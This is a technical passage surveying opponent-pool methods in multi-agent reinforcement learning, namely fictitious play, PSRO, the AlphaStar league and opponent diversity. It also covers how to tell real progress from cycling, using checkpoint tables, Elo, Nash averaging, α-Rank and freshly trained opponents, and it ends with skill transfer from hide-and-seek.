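Averaging the weights of two neural networks does not generally average their behaviour. Fictitious self-play therefore stores every version and draws one at random for each game, so the learner faces the average strategy over many games. Karthikeyan and Pant instead maintain a separate model of the average strategy. The best responses can be imperfect, as long as their errors shrink towards zero.

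In two-player zero-sum games, this process leads the average of the policies to a Nash equilibrium, but that guarantee doesn't cover the newest policy. Against an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors, a learner that always plays rock gains nothing by changing, even though paper beats it every time. To benefit from the guarantee, researchers have to keep the whole pool of policies or train one network to imitate it.

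### Choosing opponents by difficulty

As the learner improves, most of the pool becomes too weak to teach it anything. If it wins nearly every game against 90 of its 100 saved opponents, drawing them evenly wastes about nine games in ten. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, dealt with this problem when they trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II. In their method, prioritised fictitious self-play, learner A meets saved opponent B with probability

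f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C]),

where the sum runs over every candidate C in the pool and f turns a win rate into a weight. They used two versions of f:

f_hard(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ and f_var(x) = x(1 − x).

A larger p assigns more of the games to the hardest opponents. The table shows both versions for an invented pool of four opponents, with p = 2.

| Learner's win rate against the opponent | Share of games, drawn evenly | Share with f_hard | Share with f_var |
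|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25% | 0.3% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 25% | 4.3% | 25.9% |
| 50% | 25% | 26.8% | 40.5% |
| 20% | 25% | 68.6% | 25.9% |

The f_var weights are proportional to the variance of a win-or-loss reward, so they favour opponents at about the learner's level. Vinyals and colleagues used f_var for struggling agents and f_hard otherwise.

The hard weighting helps most when a few opponents have found a weakness. Suppose a learner always beats 99 of its 100 opponents and always loses to the last one. With an even draw, its average win rate is 99%, so fixing the weakness can add at most one percentage point. With f_hard, the learner plays only the opponent that beats it. This could make it forget how to beat the other 99, so Vinyals and colleagues kept updating the win rates during training. If an old opponent starts winning again, the learner goes back to playing it.

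OpenAI Five, the program that beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, used a simpler mix. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions, which it chose using a quality score for each. Playing past versions was meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to play against other opponents because it needs only a few strategies to beat its recent self.

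An opponent's difficulty can also depend on the environment. For example, a seeker that climbs well is hard to beat only where there is a ramp. MAESTRO, a method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, therefore chooses the opponent and the environment together. For each saved opponent, it keeps a separate set of environments where the learner falls furthest short of the score it could have achieved.

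### Solving the game within the pool

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, went further and treated the pool itself as a game to solve. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), repeats four steps:

1. Play the saved policies against each other and record the average scores in a table.
2. Solve this small game, for instance by finding its Nash equilibrium, which gives each player a mixture of its saved policies.
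3. Train a new policy for each player against the other player's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the pool.

The "oracle" is whatever finds the best response in step 3, in practice a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors both start with a pool containing only rock. The only solution to the game restricted to these pools is rock against rock, which is a tie. In the full game, the best response to rock is paper, which scores +1, so both players add paper to their pools.

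In the game with only rock and paper, paper does better than rock whatever the other player does, so the solution is for both players to play paper. The best response to paper is scissors, which again earns +1. Once both players add scissors, the small game is the same as the full game, and its solution is to play each option one third of the time. Every option earns 0 against this mixture, so no response improves on it and the procedure stops.

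Self-play against only the latest opponent would answer scissors with rock and restart the cycle. PSRO avoids this because it looks for a solution among all three strategies. It also finds the exact equilibrium, while fictitious play only gets closer to it. But exploitability need not fall gradually as PSRO adds strategies. The solution of the small game had an exploitability of 1 with either one or two strategies in the pool, and 0 with all three.

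Rock-paper-scissors is a worst case because the pool has to contain every strategy. Lanctot and colleagues point to evidence that the equilibrium of many longer games requires a smaller share of the possible strategies. They also show that the earlier methods are special cases of PSRO that use different mixtures in step 2. Putting all the weight on the newest saved policy gives latest-opponent self-play, and weighting all the policies equally gives fictitious play.

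An equilibrium mixture may leave out some saved policies, and the learner then gets no practice against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every saved policy a minimum share of the games. They tested this with a parallel form of PSRO in Leduc poker, a six-card version of poker. Exploitability was lowest when they spread 40% of the probability evenly over the saved policies.

In the same game, PSRO and its parallel form reduced exploitability faster at first than a neural version of fictitious play, but fictitious play eventually reached lower exploitability. Lanctot and colleagues think this is because PSRO picks one policy for a whole game, whereas fictitious play learns how to mix its actions at each decision. PSRO won more than fictitious play against weaker, fixed opponents, probably because its policies had trained to exploit the flaws of particular players.

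Lanctot and colleagues also measured how narrowly agents adapt to their training partners. They trained several pairs in laser tag, a game in which agents score by hitting each other with a beam, and then swapped partners between pairs. When the agents had simply learned side by side, swapped pairs scored 34% fewer points in total than the original pairs on one map and 72% fewer on another. With the parallel form of PSRO, the drops were only 5.5% and 15%. Agents lose no points when hit, so the game is not zero-sum. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) points out that PSRO's theoretical guarantees do not extend to such games, but the method can evidently still help in them.

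### The AlphaStar league

An opponent pool covers only the weaknesses that some saved policy happens to exploit. Vinyals and colleagues therefore added agents trained specifically to find new weaknesses, and called the whole population a league. They wanted to make the main agents strong, and trained one for each of StarCraft's three playable races. Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters looked for strategies that would beat the entire league.

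| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | 35% self-play, 50% all past players, 15% main players they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Current main agents, or their older versions when wins are too rare | All past players |
| When a frozen copy joins the league | Every 2 billion steps | After winning over 70% of games against each main agent, or after 4 billion steps | After winning over 70% of games against every player, or after 2 billion steps |
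| Return to the starting policy | Never | Each time a copy joins | 25% of the time when a copy joins |

The main agents used prioritised sampling to choose which past players to face. If there were no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters, the remaining 15% of their games were also self-play.

A main exploiter that had just returned to its starting policy would often lose nearly every game to a current main agent, leaving both with little to learn from. It could sometimes beat older main agents, so games against them were more useful for training. An exploiter did not have to be a good all-round player and could rely on a single trick, since its purpose was to make the main agents learn a defence.

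Training took 44 days, used 32 specialised processors for each of the 12 agents, and produced almost 900 saved players. The final main agents ranked above 99.8% of the human players on the game's official European server.

Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in a smaller experiment with one map, one race and only main agents. They rated the resulting agents against a fixed set of test agents and tracked each agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

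| Opponents | Elo rating | Win rate against its most difficult past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions, drawn evenly | 1,143 | 69% |
| All past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest, half prioritised past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents that played only the latest version became strong, but on average they lost more often than they won against one of their own predecessors. Agents that played only past versions forgot less but were much weaker overall, probably because they spent so much time on outdated opponents. Agents that played a mixture of the two avoided both problems. Their rating was only 21 points above that of pure self-play, which corresponds to winning slightly more than half the time, so their main advantage was that they forgot less.

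The exploiters made more difference to playing strength. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Vinyals and colleagues also compared whole leagues, with each represented by its best mixture of players against the other. This score, which measures how hard a league is to exploit, rose from 6% to 35% with main exploiters and to 62% with league exploiters as well. If every agent had the same training budget, as in the full run, the larger leagues used more computing, which may explain some of the gain.

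A league does little to help agents discover strategies. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse if it starts building aircraft without knowing how to use them. Vinyals and colleagues therefore started every agent from a policy that imitated human games and kept rewarding the main agents for following human strategies. In the smaller experiment, the rating fell from 1,540 to 149 without any human data, a far larger effect than any change in opponents had.

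### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tested these ideas in other settings, usually with much less computing power. In 2025, Karthikeyan and Pant combined fictitious play with a diffusion policy, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step to produce an action. This policy can represent several very different good responses to the same situation, whereas standard policies tend to settle on one and overfit to recent opponents. In racing and pursuit games, their method converged up to three times as fast as standard reinforcement-learning methods.

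In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) compared training against a pool of past opponents with training that discards them. They simulated two wind turbines, one behind the other. The front turbine leaves a wake of slower air, which a controller can steer away from the rear turbine by turning the front one slightly. An adversary adds errors, within set limits, to the controller's sensor readings so that the turbines produce less power.

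Quick and colleagues trained controllers and adversaries with PPO in three ways. In Arms Race, each new controller trains only against the newest adversary, which trained only against the previous controller. In Synthetic Self Play, each new controller faces all earlier adversaries and ordinary random noise, drawn evenly. In Self-Play, one controller and one adversary learn at the same time.

They then picked the best controller from each method and tested it against the strongest adversaries. The one from Arms Race did best, producing 7.9% more power in its worst case than turbines that did no steering. The worst cases of other controllers included a 32% loss and, for a controller trained only on random noise, a 39% loss.

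Arms Race did cause forgetting, even though the result above seems to contradict the case for keeping old opponents. Its sixth controller could no longer cope with random noise, and its ninth did badly even with accurate sensors. Later controllers sometimes relearned what earlier ones had lost. Controllers trained against the pool did better with accurate sensors in nearly every round, but they also stopped doing well with them after the eighth round.

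Picking the best controller afterwards favours a method whose results vary a lot, because it needs only one good round. The pool may also have left too little training against each opponent. Each round lasted 250,000 steps, so a controller facing ten opponents trained for about 25,000 steps against each, while an Arms Race controller trained for all 250,000 against one. Quick and colleagues stress that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results. Their experiment shows that a pool is not always better, but it is weak evidence for discarding old opponents as a general rule.

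Ding (2026) made a cleaner comparison, with five random seeds, in *ShuttleArena*, a simulated badminton game in which an agent chooses where and how hard to hit the shuttlecock and where to move afterwards. For the first 3 million steps, agents trained mostly against recent versions of themselves. Ding then continued the training in two ways from the same point. One branch kept the same opponents. The other drew 70% of its opponents from a wide range of older versions, favouring newer ones only moderately, 20% from the latest stage of training, and 10% from simple hand-written players.

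The agents that kept playing recent versions stopped improving at around 3 million steps, while those with the broader pool improved until between 5 and 6 million. Individual runs varied, but the average difference was clear.

Hand-written opponents also made up 10% of the broader pool, up from 5%, so the older versions may not account for all of the improvement. The ratings came from games against a fixed set of saved versions, which may have favoured agents that had trained against a similar range of opponents. Still, both branches shared their first 3 million steps, so the difference must come from the later training. Ding also played saved versions from one run against each other. Later versions usually won, but some did well against recent opponents and badly against older styles, so even a broad pool did not produce a perfectly consistent ranking.

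### What a pool costs

Keeping and testing a growing pool of policies takes a lot of computing. With two players and K policies each, PSRO has a table of K² match-ups, and adding one policy per player requires another 2K + 1. A pool of ten needs 21 new match-ups, and a pool of a hundred needs 201. With three players and a hundred policies each, the table has a million entries. Each entry is estimated from sample games, as *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) describes. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these games as the method's main use of computing and proposes a way to avoid them.

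Finding each best response also takes a lot of training. Lanctot and colleagues point out that a new policy may have to relearn basic skills before it can respond to an opponent's strategy. Their parallel version trains a fixed number of policies at the same time, each responding to slightly outdated copies of those below it. This saves time but makes the responses less exact.

Karthikeyan and Pant note that if researchers cut training short to save computing, the pool fills up with undertrained policies. Longer training does not fully solve this, because reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to find a good response, a weakness that *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) also emphasises. This makes it hard to know when to stop. In rock-paper-scissors, checking all three options can confirm that none beats the final mixture. In StarCraft, a new policy's failure to beat the pool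 may mean that the pool is near equilibrium, or only that the learner missed a winning strategy.

### Keeping the pool varied

A large pool of past opponents helps little if they all play alike. Training against ten policies that always choose rock teaches a learner no more than training against one. In fictitious play, the duplicates can even hurt, because ten copies of rock and one of paper average out to an opponent that plays rock 91% of the time.

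One solution is a diversity objective, which rewards a new policy for differing from those already in the pool:

training score = reward from the game + λ × difference from the pool.

The number λ sets how much the difference between policies counts. If it is too low, the policies remain alike, and if it is too high, a policy can score well by playing badly in an unusual way. The measure of difference also matters. If it compares only movements, a hider that spins while building the usual fort counts as different, even though seekers can beat it in the same way as other hiders.

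*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing candidates by the challenges they pose, not how they move. Each candidate plays against the current opponents, and the method ranks those opponents by how well they do against that candidate. It then groups candidates that produce similar rankings and keeps the best one in each group. The paper uses evolutionary search instead of reinforcement learning, but the same selection method could apply to an opponent pool.

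Suppose three cats chase three mice, with these invented success rates:

| | Mouse 1 | Mouse 2 | Mouse 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat A | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Cat B | 70% | 50% | 10% |
| Cat C | 20% | 60% | 90% |

Against both cat A and cat B, mouse 3 does best, followed by mouse 2 and then mouse 1. The two cats pose much the same challenge, so only A, the better one, stays as an opponent. Cat C reverses the ranking, so it stays too. A mouse that trains against A and C has to deal with two kinds of pursuit. In Pong, a cat-and-mouse game and a game with several pursuers and evaders, Anne and colleagues found that selecting opponents this way produced stronger and more varied players than selecting them by behaviour.

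AlphaStar's league encouraged variety without such a measure. Exploiters that were reset to their starting policy could develop in a new direction, and the human strategies gave the main agents a range of styles to practise. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later gave the exploiters explicit goals, which made them much better at finding weaknesses.

Keeping the pool varied takes more computation. In Anne and colleagues' method, every candidate plays every current opponent, and most of these games only determine which candidates stay. Karthikeyan and Pant write that methods for building a diverse population are sensitive to their settings, and that each additional member tends to help less than the one before.

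## How can progress be told from circling?

Researchers use opponent pools partly to stop agents from going in circles. They need a better measure than training reward to tell whether a pool has worked, because in a zero-sum game that reward can stay flat while both sides improve, or swing widely while both go in circles.

### Matches between saved versions

In *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995), Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed testing agents against past opponents. After a run of coevolution, they played the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of all earlier generations. They called the results CIAO data, for "current individual vs. ancestral opponents". In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), Nolfi and Floreano added opponents from later generations and called the full set of matches a Master Tournament.

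Researchers in reinforcement learning do the same with checkpoints, which are copies of a policy saved during training. The two tables below use invented figures to show how often each predator checkpoint catches each prey checkpoint. Only one side changes its strategy between checkpoints. Bold figures are for predators and prey saved at the same time.

Steady progress:

| | Prey 1 | Prey 2 | Prey 3 | Prey 4 |
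|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator 1 | **80%** | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Predator 2 | 80% | **20%** | 20% | 20% |
| Predator 3 | 80% | 80% | **80%** | 20% |
| Predator 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% | **20%** |

A cycle:

| | Prey 1 | Prey 2 | Prey 3 | Prey 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator 1 | **80%** | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Predator 2 | 80% | **20%** | 20% | 80% |
| Predator 3 | 20% | 80% | **80%** | 20% |
| Predator 4 | 20% | 80% | 80% | **20%** |

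The reward curve contains only the bold figures, which are 80%, 20%, 80% and 20% in both tables. The tables differ in the other figures. In the first table, later predators never do worse than earlier ones against the same prey, and later prey never do worse than earlier ones against the same predator. In the second, predator 3 can no longer catch prey 1, and predator 1 can catch prey 4 as easily as it caught prey 1.

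Chance can distort the results in a table that compares checkpoints. Ding ran 200 rallies for each entry in a table of badminton checkpoints, which leaves an uncertainty of about 7 percentage points either way when the players are evenly matched. Reducing that to 2 points would take about 2,400 rallies per entry.

### Predator and prey robots

Nolfi and Floreano used their tournament to look for arms races between two small wheeled robots in a walled arena 47 cm across. The predator had a camera with a narrow field of view. The prey could drive twice as fast but could sense the predator only within 3 or 4 cm and not from every direction. A chase ended when the predator touched the prey or after 50 seconds.

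Nolfi and Floreano ran the experiment ten times in a simulator checked against real robots. Each side was a population of 100 neural networks that evolved for 100 generations, and each network faced the best opponents from the previous ten generations. Averaged over the ten runs, later generations did no better in the tournament than earlier ones.

The robots followed the cycle in the second table above. Chasing predators caught prey that stayed still near a wall. Fast-moving prey outran the chasers but ran into predators that waited for them to come close. Staying still was then safe again, because a waiting predator did not approach. In the best run, the prey took up fast movement at generation 21, dropped it 15 generations later, and rediscovered it at generations 58 and 98.

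Nolfi and Floreano then changed the experiment in three ways to see what would make progress last:

- **Older opponents.** When each network faced ten opponents drawn at random from all previous generations, tournament scores rose through the run to near the maximum.
- **Better eyes for the prey.** When the prey had a camera with a 240-degree view, both sides improved, even against recent opponents only. The original prey could sense so little that it soon had no way to refine its escape and could only switch to another strategy.
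- **Varied arenas.** With five arenas, some containing obstacles, a few runs improved markedly, but the average rose only slightly and only for 20 generations. Avoiding obstacles is useful against any opponent, so a sudden change of strategy that loses this skill is less likely to pay off.

They also combined the first two changes. Tournament scores rose further, but in direct matches these robots tended to lose to robots that had evolved against only recent opponents. The results varied a lot between runs, so it is uncertain which method is better. Still, a tournament tests each robot only against opponents from its own run, and a rising score apparently doesn't always mean that robots are getting stronger against opponents from other runs.

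### Elo ratings

A table of 30 checkpoints is hard to take in at a glance, so researchers often reduce it to one rating per agent. In the Elo system, devised for chess, the predicted chance that agent i beats agent j is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)),

where rᵢ and rⱼ are their ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning. After each game, an agent's rating changes by K × (result − P), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32.

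Suppose rock, paper and scissors start with equal Elo ratings and play each other equally often. Each always beats one opponent and loses to the other, so its gains and losses cancel and the ratings stay about equal. Elo then gives paper a 50% chance against rock, although paper always wins. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues prove in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that the ratings settle when each agent's predicted wins add up to its actual total. Many different sets of match results have the same totals and therefore produce the same ratings.

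Balduzzi and colleagues found a real cycle among three Go programs, in which each program tended to beat one of the others and lose to the other. Two were versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one relying on a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other on a policy network, which suggests moves. The third was the program Zen.

| Match | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction | Prediction of the extended rating |
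|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gives the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The extended rating gives each agent two more numbers, which work like a position in the disc game. To compare two agents, it adds their disc-game score to the difference in their ratings. The extended rating can therefore represent a cycle, but it no longer puts the agents in a single order.

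Elo ratings also depend on how many similar agents are in the pool. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 99% of games. The three ratings are equal. If someone adds an exact copy of C, the ratings that best fit the results put B about 180 points above A, because B now has two opponents that it nearly always beats. Elo then predicts that B beats A in 74% of games, when in fact B wins 1%. Training runs easily create this problem, since an agent that stops changing for a while leaves behind many nearly identical checkpoints. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that copies can distort the extended rating too.

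Bertrand and colleagues point out that Elo can mispredict win rates even without cycles or copies. If A beats B in 75% of games and B beats C in 75%, the ratings that match these results predict that A beats C in 90%. If A actually beats C in only 76%, the ranking is still clear, but no set of ratings can reproduce all three win rates.

Despite these faults, Elo is useful because it gives each agent a single rating, which researchers can estimate without playing every match. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) works out how many games are enough to reconstruct the full table of win rates between agents from Elo ratings. But this method assumes that the game has no cycles, and a researcher studying an arms race needs to test that assumption.

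### Counting cycles

In a game where both players have the same options, the shortest cycle has three members. A pool of n checkpoints contains n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 groups of three, or 4,060 for 30 checkpoints. If a coin toss decided the winner of every pair, a quarter of these groups would form cycles. A share close to 25% therefore means the results contain hardly any ranking.

The count ignores how large each win is. Balduzzi and colleagues use the margins as well, and show that Elo can reproduce a table exactly only if every three agents satisfy

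log(p_AB/p_BA) + log(p_BC/p_CB) + log(p_CA/p_AC) = 0,

where p_AB is the probability that A beats B. In the example with 75%, 75% and 76%, the sum is about 1.04. A count of cycles would find nothing wrong there.

Counting only groups in which all three win rates are clearly above 50% removes most of the false cycles that chance creates between nearly equal checkpoints. Cycles among early checkpoints are compatible with steady progress later, but a cycle that includes both the first and last checkpoints means that the newest agent can no longer beat an older opponent it should be able to beat.

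Hide-and-seek and the predator-prey robot experiment have no three-way cycles, because agents play only against the opposing side. Their shortest possible cycle has four members, two from each side.

### Nash averaging and α-Rank

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to stop copies of an agent from distorting the ratings. The method treats the table of results as a game in which two imaginary players each pick an agent from the pool. The first player's payoff is the logarithm of the odds that their agent beats the second player's. The equilibrium of this game is a mixture of agents that no agent in the pool beats on average. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the most evenly spread one. An agent's rating is its average payoff against that mixture.

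In the example with A, B and C, each agent makes up a third of the mixture. Adding the copy of C splits C's third into two sixths, and every agent still has a rating of 0. If one agent beats all the others, it makes up the whole mixture. The mixture can therefore help show whether a training run is progressing or circling. With steady progress, the newest checkpoint makes up the whole mixture, while in an evenly balanced cycle, old and new checkpoints share it.

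However, the ratings can jump after a small change in results. Balduzzi and colleagues start with an even three-way cycle and gradually add an advantage for the first agent. All three ratings stay at 0 until the advantage reaches a threshold. Just beyond it, the mixture contains only the first agent, and the second agent's rating drops to −1.5, which corresponds to winning 18% of games. Near the threshold, a few extra games could decide whether the second agent appears level with the best or far behind.

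Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, rank agents by simulating evolution instead of solving for an equilibrium. Their method has four steps:

1. Record the average payoffs from matches between the agents.
2. Imagine a population in which everyone plays the same agent, and calculate how likely a single newcomer playing another agent is to take over. A setting called α controls how strongly takeovers favour agents with higher payoffs.
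3. Calculate what share of the time the population spends with each agent in the long run.
4. Rank the agents by that share.

When α-Rank is applied to rock, paper and scissors, the population cycles endlessly among the three and spends a third of its time with each. An old checkpoint that loses to all three would get almost none of the time when α is high. Researchers can therefore see both that a run has left its early strategies behind and that it is now circling among later ones. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for research on games, includes α-Rank partly because it handles such cycles and Elo does not.

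α-Rank also works for games with many players or different roles, where a Nash equilibrium can be extremely hard to compute. That advantage matters less in a two-player zero-sum game, because standard software solves those quickly. And the result depends on α. If it is low, weak agents can take over by luck. If it is very high, only the direction of each result counts, so a win rate of 51% has the same effect as one of 99%, and noise in a close match can change the ranking. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising α until the ranking stops changing.

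Like Elo and the checkpoint table, both methods are limited to the agents in the pool. If no seeker in the pool climbs, even ten thousand matches would not test a fort against one that does.

### Training a fresh opponent

Researchers can test an agent against opponents outside the pool by freezing it and training a new opponent to beat it. If that opponent were a perfect best response, its gain over equilibrium play would be the agent's exploitability. In large games nobody can compute a perfect best response, so the measured gain is only a lower bound on exploitability, and the true value may be much higher.

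Nolfi and Floreano ran this test by freezing the best predator and prey from each run and evolving new opponents from scratch against each one for 100 generations. In all the settings described above, the new opponents achieved perfect or nearly perfect results, even where the tournament had shown steady progress. The frozen robots had improved against their own past opponents, but a specialist could still beat them easily.

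Nolfi and Floreano suggest that some tasks have no general solution, and that on those tasks cycling is the best evolution can do and should not count as failure. This is reasonable for robots that each follow one fixed strategy, but the argument does not apply to agents that can mix strategies. A rock-paper-scissors player, for example, can do better than cycling by choosing at random.

In a harder version of the experiment, where both robots carried lamps and light sensors in an arena with 13 obstacles, the test was misleading. Eight of the ten attempts to evolve a fresh predator failed, and the best predators they produced caught the frozen prey less than 15% of the time. Yet in nine of the ten runs, predators that had evolved alongside the prey caught it at least 25% of the time. Better strategies existed, but the fresh predators didn't evolve them because they started out catching almost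 nothing, so there were no differences in performance for selection to act on.

A fall in measured exploitability can mean that an agent has become more robust, or only that learning to beat it has become harder. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by training the attackers of every frozen checkpoint for the same amount of time and by starting some attackers from saved policies that already play well. They should report the largest gain that any attacker achieves. Researchers have run the same kind of test on strong Go programs, with large computing budgets.

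### What changed in the agents' behaviour

Win rates show that an agent has changed but not how. Baker and colleagues note that a rising Elo rating does not reveal whether agents have found a new strategy or become better at an old one. Their counts of moved and locked objects helped distinguish the two, but did not clearly separate surfing on a box from dragging it. Researchers also have to devise suitable statistics for each new environment.

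Simple statistics can at least reveal a return to old behaviour. Nolfi and Floreano plotted each generation's average speed and distance from the opponent. The prey fell into a slow cluster and a fast one, and each contained robots from both early and late generations.

Agents may also behave differently because their opponents put them in different situations. Ding controlled for this by testing badminton checkpoints from different stages of training in the same fixed situations. The checkpoints still chose different shots, so the policy itself must have changed.

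Ding then showed that the positioning the agents had learned helped them win. After each shot, a player must choose where to wait for the reply. Ding kept the final agents' shots but made them always return to the centre. Their Elo rating, averaged over five training runs, fell from about 1,683 to 1,429, a gap that corresponds to the original agent winning about 81% of games against the altered one.

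Watching for new strategies by eye becomes impractical as environments grow. The ranking comparison that Anne and colleagues use to choose varied opponents could help automate the job. Suppose each new seeker plays the same panel of three frozen hiders, with these invented success rates:

| Seeker | Hider that runs | Hider in a fort, ramps loose | Hider in a fort, ramps locked |
|---|---|---|---|
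| Chaser | 70% | 10% | 5% |
| Better chaser | 85% | 15% | 8% |
| Ramp user | 70% | 75% | 5% |

A seeker that gets better at chasing has higher success rates, but the order of difficulty among the hiders stays the same. A seeker that learns to use ramps changes the order, because the fort with loose ramps becomes the easiest target. A program could flag every change in the order for a person to inspect. It would miss ramp use if the test panel contained only hiders that run, and it would raise false alarms when two success rates are nearly equal. It also could not describe the new strategy, so someone would still have to watch a few games.

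### A practical test for progress

A researcher who wants to claim that an arms race has made progress could combine these measurements as follows:

1. Save both sides' policies at regular intervals in several independent training runs.
2. Play every saved policy against every saved opponent from the same run, with enough games to detect the differences that matter.
3. Play policies from one run against opponents from the others, which they have never met.
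4. Train fresh attackers against early, middle and late policies, with equal training and several starting points.
5. Identify the new behaviour in fixed situations, then block it and check that the agent does worse.
6. Let one side continue training against a frozen old rival, to check that the new behaviour really is a response to the rival's change.

Steps 2 to 4 separate progress from circling, and the table shows how to read the most common combinations.

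| Do later policies do better against their own past opponents? | Against opponents from other runs? | Do fresh attackers gain less? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Broad progress |
| Yes | Yes | No | Stronger general play with weaknesses that a specialist can exploit |
| Yes | No | No | Adaptation to the opponents of one run |
| No | No | No | Circling or forgetting |

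Step 2 is enough to support the weaker claim that agents can still beat every opponent they have met so far. The claim that they have become harder to beat also needs step 4, and even then it is limited by how well the attackers can learn. Steps 5 and 6 provide the evidence that the progress came from an arms race rather than from two sides improving independently.

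## Do skills learned in competition carry over to other tasks?

An agent can keep improving against every opponent in its game and still be of little use on other tasks. Baker and colleagues tested their hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions but no opponents. They compared these agents with networks that started from random weights and with agents first trained to seek out novelty.

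### Five tasks without opponents

| Task | What the agent has to do | How the hide-and-seek agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls to the left or right, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than the novelty seekers |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both |
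| Construction from a blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Surround a cylinder with boxes | Same final score as the untrained networks, but slightly slower to learn |

For four of the tasks, Baker and colleagues reset each network's final layer to random weights and then fine-tuned the network (trained it further on the new task). For object counting, they froze the network and trained only a small classifier that took its memory as input, so that task measures what the agent remembers rather than how fast it learns.

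Training in hide-and-seek helped modestly on three of the five tasks. The comparison may have slightly favoured the agents trained to seek novelty, because Baker and colleagues removed the ramps from those agents' training arena for the four tasks that have no ramps.

The result for shelter construction is surprising because the agents had spent hundreds of millions of games building forts. OpenAI writes that the agents clearly had the skill to move objects precisely, but could not use it in other contexts with only a little further training.

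### Results by stage

Baker and colleagues also tested policies saved at each of the six stages on the tasks. If the arms race had built general abilities, policies from later stages should have done better.

Skills learned in competition carried over to the lock-and-return task, where scores rose with every stage and the stage-six policy did 20% better than the stage-one policy. But the later policies had also played far more games. Agents that had kept chasing and fleeing for as long, without discovering forts, might have learned to navigate equally well.

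In object counting, the stage-one policy did much better than all the baselines, but later policies lost the ability. Baker and colleagues do not explain the loss. The skill may have faded once no reward maintained it.

Scores on the two construction tasks depended little on which stage a policy came from. A policy from stage one, before any agent had used a tool, did about as well as policies from later stages, when agents had learned to build forts, climb ramps and surf on boxes.

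### Are the skills entangled?

Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills are hard to fine-tune because they are entangled. In an entangled network, the weights that control how an agent moves a box also affect when and why it does so, so training it to move boxes for a new purpose disrupts how it moves them. They conjecture that the agents reused ways of representing the arena on the three successful tasks, whereas the other two would have required reusing whole skills.

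The shelter result has simpler explanations. The final layer turns the network's internal features into actions, so resetting it may have destroyed part of the skill. Researchers could check this by keeping the layer, since the new tasks use the same actions. The skill may also have been too specific, because a hider builds around itself, often against a wall, while the shelter task requires it to build around a cylinder in an empty room. And since networks that started untrained reached the same final score, earlier training could only have helped agents learn the task faster.

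A more direct test would separate skill from strategy during training. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two-part agents and trained them against past versions of themselves in games such as sumo, air hockey and boxing. The upper part receives information about the whole game and picks one of five or six skills every ten steps. The lower part carries out the skill but receives information only about the agent's own body, so its movements cannot depend directly on what the opponent is doing. An extra reward encourages the skills to differ from one another.

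After training, people replaced the upper part of the network and chose which skills the agents used. They guided the agents through a maze and had them push a cube, with no further training. Skills learned in competition can evidently be reused for other tasks if the network keeps them separate from strategy. But because people did the planning, this does not show that mixing skills with strategy held back the hide-and-seek agents. Researchers could test this by training hide-and-seek agents with the same two-part design, freezing the lower part, and checking whether a new upper part learns to build shelters faster than an ordinary network does.

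### Competition compared with curiosity

The novelty seekers were there to test a second claim, that competition is a better source of skills than intrinsic motivation, in which an agent earns reward for exploring. In the version Baker and colleagues mainly used, an agent that reaches state S receives

0.1/√N(S),

where N(S) is the number of times S has occurred so far. The first visit earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01.

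The agent's behavior depended on what counted as a state. When the state included only the boxes' positions, the agent moved around a lot and kept pushing boxes to new places. When Baker and colleagues added the boxes' rotation and velocity, the agent moved the boxes less. Agents that used the full set of observations moved them least. Random network distillation, a method designed for complex observations, did only slightly better with the full set.

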